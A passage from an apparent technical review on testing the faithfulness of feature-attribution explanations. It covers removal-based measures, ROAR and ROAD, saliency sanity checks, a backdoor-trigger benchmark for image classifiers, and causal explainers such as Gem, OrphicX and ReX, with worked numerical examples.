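They then prove that measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model that scores 20 when all four of its features are present. Dividing all the scores by 20 would turn them into probabilities. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The infidelity test uses only these single removals, while the other two measures use the two features with the highest attributions.

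| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each list of attributions scores best on one measure. The list in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it comes last on the other two measures. Features 3 and 4 act as backups for each other, so removing either one lowers the output by at most 2 points, while removing both lowers it by 19. Removing one feature at a time can't reveal this, but comprehensiveness measures it directly. The calculations are all correct, and more data would not settle which list is the most faithful.

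Shanklin and colleagues consider three sources of such disagreements. Researchers might have conflicting ideas of what faithfulness is. They might agree on exactly what to measure but use instruments with different errors. Or they might share a general requirement that leaves important details open. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the third and call faithfulness "incompletely specified".

This argument starts from the idea that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. A list of attributions isn't a definite claim, because a reader can take it as a set of predicted score changes, as a ranking, or as a way to select the most important features. A rationale can likewise mean that the prediction depends on certain words or that those words are enough to support it. The claim to test has to be chosen based on the explanation's intended use.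 The explanation can then pass or fail that test, so the argument does not imply that all explanations are equally faithful.

This argument is convincing for the measures in the table, which plainly test different claims. It is less decisive against rival ideas of faithfulness, because the framework admits only measures that compare the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. The framework would exclude, for example, a measure based on the idea that a faithful explanation must trace the model's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion may hold only for the measures the framework admits.

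The choice of comparisons also includes how the test removes a feature. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) found that changing the replacement strategy could make any one of three attribution methods for text rank first. The framework also takes the score as given. The score can be a probability or a logit, and the same measure can favour different explanations depending on which it uses.

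### Which score should the test read?

Nguyen proposes that a faithfulness test should change only the features that can receive attribution and measure the same score that the attributions explain. For a language model's answer, this means changing the prompt and scoring the original answer again, because having the model write a new answer would test a different output.

A test that breaks this rule gives misleading results for the spam filter. Attributions of 3 and 2 describe the log-odds perfectly, but if we judge them by drops in probability, their infidelity is 9.85, compared with 0.022 for the Shapley values of the probability. Most of this gap comes from a difference in units, which we can remove by multiplying both attributions by the constant that fits best, about 0.119. Their infidelity then falls to 0.015, which is lower than that of the Shapley values. We can't tell from either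 score that the attributions explain the log-odds without error.

Tests that use only the ranking avoid the problem of units, but they can still mislead. In the earlier classifier with logits of 5a + b for cat and 5a for dog, fur (a) contributes 5 to the cat logit and b contributes 1. Removing fur lowers the cat logit from 6 to 1, which matches its attribution, but leaves the probability of cat at 0.731. In a test based on probabilities, the top-ranked feature would therefore appear not to matter. Removing a feature can even lower the cat logit while making cat more probable, as happens when the cat logit falls by 3 and the dog logit falls by 5.

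Probability rises with log-odds, so for one input and a fixed number of removed features, both measures rank explanations in the same order. Averaging over inputs can reverse that order. Suppose two methods each explain the same two spam messages, both with log-odds of 4. Removing method A's top word lowers the log-odds by 3 in each message. Removing method B's top word lowers the log-odds by 5 in one message and has no effect on the other. Method A has the larger average drop in log-odds (3 against 2.5), but method B has the larger average drop in probability (0.357 against 0.251), because its one effective removal takes the log-odds from 4 to -1, across the steepest part of the sigmoid.

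Some researchers measure faithfulness using the probability, and others use the logit. *Every Component Is a Lookup* tests token rankings on 300 sentences by replacing tokens step by step. It records the probability of the predicted next token instead of the raw logit used in the original version of the test, to avoid the shared shifts in logits described earlier. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) runs its deletion and insertion tests on the logit, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes.

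The second choice is consistent if the attributions explain the logit. But *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* also divides each logit by the logit of the original input before computing the area, which makes the result depend on an arbitrary offset. In the cat example, removing fur leaves 1/6 of the original logit, or 17%. If we add 100 to every logit, the classifier behaves exactly as before, but removing fur now appears to leave 101/106, or 95%. Measuring the score that the attributions explain makes a test fair to the method, but doesn't establish that the score is worth explaining.

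A test can also count how often the predicted label changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does this while removing 5% of the tokens at a time. The paper points out that Value Zeroing, which measures how zeroing each feature changes the prediction, should in theory have the advantage when the test measures changes in probability, but may lose it when the test counts changed labels. In the spam filter, removing either word alone leaves the probability above one half, so counting changed labels can't separate the two rankings. Even when the test measures probabilities, the advantage isn't guaranteed. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the attributions that exactly matched the effects of removing single features did worst when two features were removed together.

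### Can attributions fail completeness and still rank features well?

Completeness corresponds to infidelity with a single comparison, in which all the words are removed, so it checks only the sum of the attributions. Attributions of 5 for "free" and 0 for "winner" satisfy it on the log-odds scale. Gradient × input fails it on the probability scale, where its attributions fall 88% short of the total, but still ranks the words correctly.

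Nguyen found a similar contrast in OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model on which Integrated Gradients often failed completeness. When Nguyen fixed the choice of subnetworks to the one the model makes for the real input, the median error fell by about two thirds, to 37% of the change in score with 50 steps and 17% with 200. The same code satisfied completeness almost exactly on a linear model, so a programming mistake did not cause the failures.

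Nguyen then tested the rankings by deletion and insertion, altering 12 positions in the input and comparing the area under each curve with the areas for five random orderings. The attributions beat the random orderings on 91% of the generated tokens for deletion and 78% for insertion. Across tokens, the completeness error correlated only weakly with the advantage over random orderings (-0.26 for deletion and -0.22 for insertion). Tokens with larger errors tended to have slightly worse rankings, but the error did not reliably identify the bad rankings.

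Nguyen concludes that judging these attributions by completeness would reject rankings that the faithfulness test shows to be correct. "Correct" is too strong, because a ranking can beat a random order and still be far from the best one. Nguyen also attributed the logit of each token but lists the log-probability as the score for this kind of explanation, so the tests follow Nguyen's own rule only if they also measure the logit. The results do show that a large completeness error is not enough reason to discard a ranking. But it is a good reason not to read the individual attributions as amounts of the score, because they do not add up to the change in score they are supposed to explain.

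## How far can faithfulness scores be trusted?

When a faithfulness test alters an input, the model's output may change merely because the altered input is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

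### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed the remove and retrain (ROAR) test. They use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as they replace more pixels.

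One experiment tested the effect of retraining the model after removing features, using artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early even when features were removed in this order, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

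Hooker and colleagues tested attribution methods on three photo datasets by removing pixels. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, no matter how many pixels they removed, and no better than a simple edge detector that ignores the network. SmoothGrad's averaging did not help. Two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared (which averages the squared gradients) and VarGrad (which takes the variance of the gradients), did far better than random.

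ROAR tests different models from the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR's results therefore depend more on which features matter in the dataset than on which ones the original model uses. For the earlier model that returns x1 and ignores its copy, x2, a faithful attribution ranks x1 first. But if we remove x1, a new model can learn from x2 without losing any accuracy, and ROAR would count this against the correct attribution.

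Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels very probably informed the original model too. They also argue that redundant features will be detectable because accuracy will drop sharply once the last copy is removed. Such a drop can reveal redundancy in the data, but not which copy the original model used.

Another problem is that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a blank patch on the same side, and a retrained network can infer the side from the patch. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the researchers trained a network on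 the patterns of removed pixels alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

They describe the leak with mutual information. If C is the class, M is the pattern of removed pixels (the mask) and x' is the altered image, then

I(x'; C) = I(x'; C | M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C | x')

The left side is the class information available to the retrained network. The first term on the right is the part from the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third is the class information the mask would add to what is already in the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour, the altered image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the class information leaked by the mask's shape.

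Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes it hard to detect which pixels were removed. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. They then compared the rankings of eight attribution methods under different versions of the test.

| Versions compared | Rank correlation with a fixed colour | Rank correlation with neighbour averages |
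|---|---|---|
| Most and least important pixels removed first, with retraining | -0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important pixels removed first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now makes little difference, ROAD skips it and tests the original model, which cuts the time to evaluate one attribution method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The new filling also changed the ranking of four versions of Integrated Gradients. When the most important pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version moved from last place to first, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done best under ROAR, came third and fourth. Hooker and colleagues used other datasets, so this does not overturn their result, but it casts doubt on their conclusion about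 SmoothGrad.

More consistent results can still share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurriness in attribution maps biases the scores of both ROAR and ROAD.

Another solution is to train the model on inputs with missing features from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that a removal test is valid only if training covered the altered inputs. Their company, Guide Labs, built a language model called Steerling-8B that learns by filling in masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all, so a masked token is a normal part of its input. This avoids both the strange inputs and the change of model, but it doesn't help with a classifier already trained in the ordinary way. An attribution method may also choose combinations of tokens that the random masking in training rarely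 produces.

### Do the measures agree?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett and colleagues assessed the reliability of faithfulness measures as one would assess that of a psychological test. One check compares the scores that different measures give to the same attribution maps. Another tests whether the images that score well with one attribution method also score well with others. A related check tests whether the attribution methods rank in the same order on each image. Rong and colleagues summarise the result as "an alarmingly low agreement" between measures.

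Later work has partly explained this disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues showed that some measures test different claims, so they need not agree. But the ROAD results show that some of the disagreement was an artefact of how removed pixels were filled in. A different way of filling them in raised the correlation between two removal orders from about zero to about 0.6.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of these checks, points out that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. The deletion test, for example, starts from the model's probability for the original image, so an image that starts at 0.99 will tend to have a larger area under its curve than one that starts at 0.40, whichever method ranks the pixels. Different methods' scores could therefore rise and fall together from image to image without measuring faithfulness.

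### Do attributions change when the model changes?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed tests that remove no features. One test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time or progressively through the whole network, and compares the attribution maps before and after. Another compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. If a map stays the same when the network has learned something different or nothing at all, it reveals little about what the network learned.

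Only two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For a handwritten zero, most methods produced similar maps whether the network had learned from real or random labels. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM were among the methods that failed, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Whether a method passed sometimes depended on how the researchers measured similarity, because some numerical measures separated maps that looked almost identical.

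*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged these results by showing that they depend on the images. In an image of a handwritten zero on a blank background, there is little to highlight except the digit. The paper instead used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either.

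A more recent experiment supports the original suspicion for ordinary photographs. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, kept the network the same but used each method to explain a randomly chosen wrong class. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, guided backpropagation's maps for the right and wrong classes scored 0.98, compared with 0.61 for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

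If a method fails such a test on images where it could have passed, that is a serious warning. Passing is only weak evidence in a method's favor, because even a method that returned new random numbers every time would produce unrelated maps before and after the change, and so would pass.

### Planting a known answer

If researchers knew which features a model relied on, they could check attributions directly. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) try to gain this knowledge by planting a backdoor. They add a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training images and relabel those images as a chosen class. The trained network then assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class.

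After an attribution method explains one of these predictions, Yang and colleagues restore the pixels it ranked highest to their values in the clean copy of the image. If the ranking found the trigger, the network should stop predicting the planted class. They record how often the network still predicts that class and what fraction of the trigger's pixels the method ranked near the top. They use the same network throughout, and each partly restored image lies between a clean image and one with the trigger, both of which resemble the training data. They acknowledge that this only reduces the problem of strange inputs.

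Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better with probabilities, and path methods with logits. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad located the trigger better with logits, but neither score was consistently better for restoring the right class. These patterns held whether Yang and colleagues measured recovery in logits or in probabilities, so they don't simply result from using the same score for the explanation and the test.

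The gap between logits and probabilities was smaller on datasets with more classes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax. But their datasets also differ in image size and content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

Only the trigger pixels changed, so they must be what turned a clean image into one that the network assigns to the planted class. But this answer uses the clean image as the baseline, and the methods in the benchmark use other baselines or none. Suppose the planted class has a logit of 10 × trigger - 4 × dog, and the photograph contains both. The trigger contributes 10 whether the baseline is the clean photograph or a black image. The dog contributes nothing relative to the clean photograph, which also contains the dog, but -4 relative to the black image. An Integrated Gradients map with a black baseline would therefore correctly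 mark the dog, but each dog pixel it ranks highly takes a place that could have gone to a trigger pixel.

The trigger also doesn't determine how to divide credit among its pixels. If the network learned to respond to only one corner of the watermark, a method that marked just that corner would be correct but would find only a small fraction of the trigger. Restoring the pixels would show that the method was right, so the benchmark's two scores can conflict.

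A planted trigger is also a single, strong shortcut, whereas the evidence for a natural class may be spread over many weak features. Success in the benchmark is good evidence that a method can find such a shortcut. The benchmark doesn't include SHAP, LIME, occlusion, LRP or DeepLIFT, so we can't use it to compare them.

### Training attributions to pass the test

If a faithfulness score is a good measure, it makes sense to optimise it directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with Ra-NEM, a second network that reads the classifier's internal activations and ranks the pixels. Its training follows from the formula for the insertion test:

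insertion area = (1/d) Σ_k p(x with only its top k pixels)

where d is the number of pixels, k runs from 1 to d, and p is the probability of the class predicted for the full image. The area is an average over k. Training can therefore pick k at random, keep the top k pixels, and adjust the second network to raise p. A sudden cut-off between kept and removed pixels has no useful slope, so Møller and colleagues add random noise to the scores and use a smooth approximation of the cut-off when they compute gradients. At each step they replace the removed pixels with zeros, a blurred copy or random noise.

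In a test on four image classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Ra-NEM's score (insertion area minus deletion area) averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, which tests many random masks on each image, and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds per explanation, compared with 12.8 for RISE. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 less than RISE. Optimising a score in training doesn't guarantee the best result on new images, because Ra-NEM has to predict a good ranking without trying any masks on the image.

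Møller and colleagues also report 0.607 for Ra-NEM on ResNet-50 alone, compared with 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. That comparison is unreliable because the figures given for the gradient methods are identical to their averages over all four classifiers.

Ra-NEM's high scores show that the classifier tends to keep its original prediction when only the top-ranked pixels remain. But the second network can learn any pattern of masking that has this effect, including one that works because of the mask's shape. For example, a bird-shaped window might lead the classifier to predict a bird whatever pixels are inside it. The score alone is not enough to tell whether the mask works this way or because it keeps the pixels that the classifier relied on in the full photograph.

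Møller and colleagues found that removing 16.8% of the image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change ResNet-50's predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE. Ra-NEM's maps were also the most stable when they added noise to the input, and they changed when the classifier's weights were randomised. However, the 16.8% figure comes from replacing pixels with zeros, one of the three replacements used in training. A separate check on the insertion and deletion scores used only those three replacements.

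CXPlain had a similar advantage in its 2019 tests. A stronger test would use a kind of replacement that Ra-NEM was not trained on. Infidelity would not be a fair alternative, because Møller and colleagues intend the scores only to rank effects, not to measure their size.

### Separating the causes of a better score

A new method can also score well for a reason other than the one its designers give. Several recent versions of Integrated Gradients use a generative model, a network that turns random noise into realistic images. They run the model backward to convert a photograph into noise, use that noise as the baseline, and follow the model's curved path back to the photograph. Their designers hope this path will avoid unrealistic images. But these methods change both the baseline and the path, so a higher score doesn't show which change helped.

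Kavak and Wachinger separated the two on three datasets and two classifiers, using nine measures of faithfulness, location and sensitivity to the chosen class. They first straightened the path while keeping its endpoints. They then swapped the noise baselines between photographs, and finally replaced them with fresh random noise that needed no generative model. The table gives average results for the main versions.

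| Baseline | Path | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Straight | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Noise from a diffusion model | Curved | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Noise from a flow model | Curved | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One image of random noise | Straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 images of random noise | Straight | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Each step involved 48 comparisons per generative model. Straightening the path significantly improved the diffusion model's results in 33 comparisons and worsened them in 3. For the flow model, it improved results in 10 and worsened them in 13. Swapping the baselines between photographs lowered the deletion area in all 12 settings, so making a baseline for a specific photograph gave no advantage on that measure. Fresh noise with a straight path did better than the full diffusion method in 40 comparisons and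 worse in none. It did better than the flow method in 23 and worse in 5.

These results support Kavak and Wachinger's conclusion that the generative models are unnecessary, although the flow model's curved path helped on some measures. Kavak and Wachinger also criticise an earlier method, DiffIG, for guiding its path with a model trained on the same score used to test it. But DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score when its designers switched the guidance off, so the guidance contributed little to that score.

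The improvement over a black baseline is harder to interpret. The tests replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour. Random noise averages out to mid-grey, which is close to that colour, unlike black. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives dark pixels almost no credit, even though replacing them with the average colour changes the image. Part of the black baseline's poor score may therefore come from the test using a different colour to represent missing pixels. Kavak and Wachinger say that using the average colour avoids off-distribution artefacts, but Hooker and colleagues also used it when their network's accuracy fell to 0.5%.

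### Testing attributions by steering

Researchers can also change a model's internal activations instead of its input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features. The study trained two classifiers on 32,768 such features from the middle of GPT-2 Small to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used SHAP and other methods to explain the classifiers' log-odds. It then increased one feature at a time in GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

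The table shows rank correlations between attributions and steering effects for 116 features. The importance column compares their sizes, and the direction column also accounts for their signs.

| Classifier | Attribution | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP and Integrated Gradients (identical here) | 0.256 | -0.054 |
| Logistic regression | Classifier's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
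| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | -0.157 |
| Small neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | -0.046 |

The three importance correlations for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were statistically significant, but none of their direction correlations were. For the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed with each other much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they identify what drives the model. Even the importance correlations are fragile, because no correlation remained significant when the study repeated the test on random samples of 20 features and corrected for the number of tests.

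The low correlations don't show that SHAP misdescribed the classifiers, because the test measured GPT-2's own output, while SHAP explained classifiers trained on GPT-2's activations. A classifier may use a feature that GPT-2 ignores, or ignore one that GPT-2 uses, so even a perfect explanation of the classifier could fail a test on GPT-2.

The study's averaging of attributions also makes the result on direction less surprising. For the logistic regression, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and its average activation in a background sample. The study averaged these signed values over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset as the background, so the differences largely cancel and the average's sign depends mostly on sampling error. The classifier's weights don't have this problem, and they predicted the direction of steering fairly well.

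Attributions for individual sentences avoid the cancellation. The study compared them with the effect of switching off each active feature, and the correlations for direction were 0.144 for the logistic regression and 0.094 for the neural network. These correlations were higher than those for the averaged attributions but still weak.

The study also tested edited sentences, where the source of the change in sentiment was known. When it added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above an unchanged one in 79% of comparisons (chance is 50%). When it deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the figure was only 52%, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. The study suggests that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so no single feature stands out.

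## What do causal explainers try to preserve?

Changing an input and recording the effect on the output is a simple causal experiment, so almost any removal-based method could arguably be called causal. Researchers who call their explainers causal usually mean something more specific, but they define a cause differently and therefore judge explanations by different tests. Depending on the definition, an explanation may have to keep the prediction accurate, the inputs realistic, or the predicted class unchanged. A related group of methods tries to preserve the model's output probabilities and makes no causal claim.

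### Predictive accuracy: Granger causality and Gem

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a definition of cause based only on prediction, with no reference to mechanisms. One variable Granger-causes another if we can predict the second better with all the available information than with all of it except the first variable. A falling barometer therefore Granger-causes a storm if no other available data provide the same warning.

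CXPlain applies this idea to input features. Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, apply it to networks that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Their method, Gem, explains a prediction with a small subgraph containing the edges that mattered most. It defines the causal contribution of an edge e as

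Δ_e = L(y, f(G without e)) - L(y, f(G))

where G is the graph, f is the network, L is the loss used to train it, and y is the true label. An edge is therefore a cause if removing it makes the network less accurate.

Using the true label conflicts with Gem's purpose, which is to explain the network's prediction. The conflict is small when the prediction is correct, because an edge that supports the true class also supports the predicted class. But if the prediction is wrong, the edges that produced it increase the loss and get negative contributions.

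Gem's next step can then delete those edges. Because the effects of edges overlap, Gem does not simply rank them by Δ_e. It goes through them from the smallest contribution to the largest and tries removing each one. If the loss does not rise, the edge is gone for good. If the loss rises, the edge stays and the rise becomes its weight. Where the explanation has to be connected, as a chemical group does, Gem keeps only the largest connected piece. It then discards the edges with the lowest weights until the subgraph is small enough. (The printed pseudocode subtracts the two losses in the opposite order, which would discard the most important edges first. This is presumably a misprint.)

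We can run the same procedure on the spam filter, with words in place of edges. Suppose a legitimate message contains both "free" and "winner", so the filter wrongly classifies it as spam. Removing "free" lowers the loss from 4.018 to 1.313, and then removing "winner" lowers it to 0.313, so the procedure deletes both words. The filter classifies the remaining empty message as legitimate, so the result doesn't explain why it classified the original as spam. If y were the filter's predicted label rather than the true label, both words would stay, with weights of 0.295 for "free" and 0.109 for "winner".

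Lin, Lan and Li explained networks that were 88.5% accurate on Mutag, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, and 78.6% accurate on NCI1, a set of compounds screened against cancer cells. The conflict could therefore affect about one molecule in nine in Mutag and one in five in NCI1.

Like CXPlain, Gem then trains a second network to predict these weights, so explaining a new graph requires no label. Lin, Lan and Li train Gem on changes in accuracy, but they evaluate it without the true label, by checking whether the original network predicts the same class from each subgraph as it did from the full graph.

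On an artificial dataset in which a node's label depends on its place in a house-shaped pattern, Gem's six-edge explanations kept the predicted class in 97.1% of cases, compared with 88.2% for GNNExplainer, an earlier method that searches for a new subgraph for every input. On Mutag, with 15 edges, about half of an average molecule, Gem kept the class in 66.3% of cases and GNNExplainer in 67.1%. The subgraphs that Gem computes directly kept it in 90.7%, so most of Gem's failures probably come from the second network's imitation of them. The second network is much faster than GNNExplainer, taking 0.5 milliseconds per explanation on the artificial data, compared with 265.

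### Influence on the output, within the data distribution

Removing edges or pixels often creates inputs unlike anything in the data. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by changing the latent factors, or hidden settings, of a generative model g that produces realistic inputs. The causal factors, α, should control whatever the classifier responds to, and the other factors, β, should control the remaining variation. The model produces an input X = g(α, β), and the classifier assigns a probability to each possible value of the class Y given X.

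To measure the influence of α on Y, they use information flow, which Ay and Polani introduced in 2008:

I(α → Y) = Σ_α p(α) Σ_Y p(Y | do(α)) log [ p(Y | do(α)) / Σ_α' p(α') p(Y | do(α')) ]

Here do(α) means an intervention that sets α from outside. For continuous factors, the sums over α become integrals. The flow is zero if setting α never changes the class probabilities. Mutual information has the same formula with p(Y | α) in place of p(Y | do(α)), so it measures what we learn about Y by observing α.

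In the earlier model that returns x1 and ignores its copy, x2, the mutual information between x2 and the output is one bit, but the information flow from x2 is zero.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the two quantities are equal in their own causal graph, where α and β are independent and affect Y only through X. The reason is visible in two formulas:

p(Y | do(α)) = Σ_β p(β) p(Y | α, β)

p(Y | α) = Σ_β p(β | α) p(Y | α, β)

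If α and β are independent, p(β | α) equals p(β) and the right-hand sides match. Training can then use ordinary mutual information, estimated from samples. The generative model is the g that maximises

I(α; Y) + λ × D( p(g(α, β)), p(X) )

where D measures how closely the generated inputs resemble the data and λ sets the importance of that resemblance. If λ is too small, the factors chase influence at the expense of realism. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives a high probability only when two conditions both hold. With a small λ, both causal factors point in the single direction that changes the output most. With a larger λ, they separate and represent the data better.

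The objective contains no true labels. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues state as a principle that an explanation should be based on the classifier's output, not the true classes. A factor that regularly causes the classifier to make errors can therefore have a large information flow.

One test of the method used a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, with one causal factor and seven others. Changing the causal factor turned 3s into 8s and changed the predicted class, while changing the other factors altered features such as slant and thickness without changing the predicted class. Another test used a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, and replaced one factor at a time with a random value. Replacing a causal factor lowered accuracy considerably, while replacing any of the others hardly changed it.

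Unlike a heatmap, these explanations can separate slant from shape even when both involve the same pixels. But a person has to decide from the generated images what each factor represents. The causal interpretation also depends on the assumed graph, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge, because mutual information generally measures correlation.

Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, dispute the assumption that the factors are independent. The middle and bottom strokes of a letter E, for example, tend to occur together, and treating such concepts as independent can give a poor estimate of their influence. Tran and colleagues keep information flow as the measure but estimate from the data how often combinations of concepts occur. They also replace the continuous causal factors with on/off switches.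 Their method can explain that a classifier reads a letter as E because it has a bottom stroke (without it, the classifier would read F), a middle stroke (without it, C) and no right stroke (with one, B).

### OrphicX and the model's own probabilities

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *OrphicX*, bring information flow to graph neural networks, and here it no longer equals mutual information. Their generative model divides its latent features into causal ones, Z_c, and spurious ones, Z_s, and uses both to reconstruct a graph's edges. The classifier also reads the attributes of the nodes, X, such as the element of each atom. These attributes are a confounder, meaning that they affect both the graph's structure and the prediction. To remove their influence, OrphicX averages over the attributes as they occur in the whole dataset:

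p(y | do(Z_c)) = Σ_X p(y | Z_c, X) p(X)

Suppose a classifier depends only on an attribute that half of all graphs have, and gives a probability of 0.9 with the attribute and 0.1 without it. Suppose also that 90% of graphs with some latent feature have the attribute, compared with 10% of graphs without the feature. The average probability is then 0.82 among graphs with the latent feature and 0.18 among the others, so the feature looks influential. The formula above gives 0.5 in both cases, which is correct because the feature has no effect.

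The complete objective is to minimise

-I(Z_c → y) + λ1 × L_VGAE + λ2 × (share of edges kept) + λ3 × KL( f(G_c), f(G) )

L_VGAE is the generative model's loss, which is small when reconstructed graphs resemble real ones. The last term measures how much the network's class probabilities for the explanatory subgraph, G_c, differ from those for the whole graph. The other two terms favour influential features and small subgraphs.

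In OrphicX, a subgraph should therefore keep the probabilities of all the classes close to their original values, as well as preserve the predicted class. Training uses no true labels, and Lin, Lan and colleagues state that they want to understand the network's predictions "rather than the ground truth labels". If the network misclassifies a molecule, a good subgraph should lead it to make the same mistake.

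On Mutag, OrphicX kept the predicted class in 71.2% to 83.2% of cases across five subgraph sizes, compared with 66.4% to 81.8% for Gem. Lin, Lan and colleagues also added noise to the latent features to check how well the causal ones were separated from the spurious ones. Adding the largest amount of noise to the causal features lowered the network's accuracy from 93.5% to 82.6%, while adding the same amount to the spurious features lowered it only to 92.6%.

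The comparison with Gem may be sensitive to the experimental set-up. On the house-shaped patterns, with five edges, Gem's original paper reports that Gem kept the class in 93.4% of cases and GNNExplainer in 82.4%. In *OrphicX*, the corresponding figures are 64.7% and 67.6%, which puts GNNExplainer ahead.

### The predicted class: actual causality and ReX

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the theory of actual causality to determine what caused a particular event. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a set of facts is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold. First, the facts and the event both occurred. Second, changing the facts, possibly while holding some other variables at their actual values, would have prevented the event. Third, no smaller set of those facts meets the first two conditions.

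Their tool, ReX, applies this theory to a fully masked image. A set of pixels is an explanation if uncovering it restores the original class and no smaller set within it does the same. Chockler and colleagues prove that this matches the definition of an actual cause if the masked image has a different class from the original. But the event explained in the proof is that the masked image does not get the original class, and its cause is that these pixels are hidden.

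If the spam filter marks a message as spam when the probability exceeds one half, the answer depends on the choice of event. In the message with both words, the two words together are the actual cause of the verdict, because removing only one leaves the verdict unchanged. Adding either word to an empty message produces the verdict, so each word is a complete explanation in ReX's sense.

Finding exact explanations is impractical. Checking whether a set of pixels restores the class takes one run of the classifier, but showing that no smaller subset does so can require checking an enormous number of subsets. Chockler and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method. ReX therefore ranks the pixels approximately and builds an explanation from the ranking.

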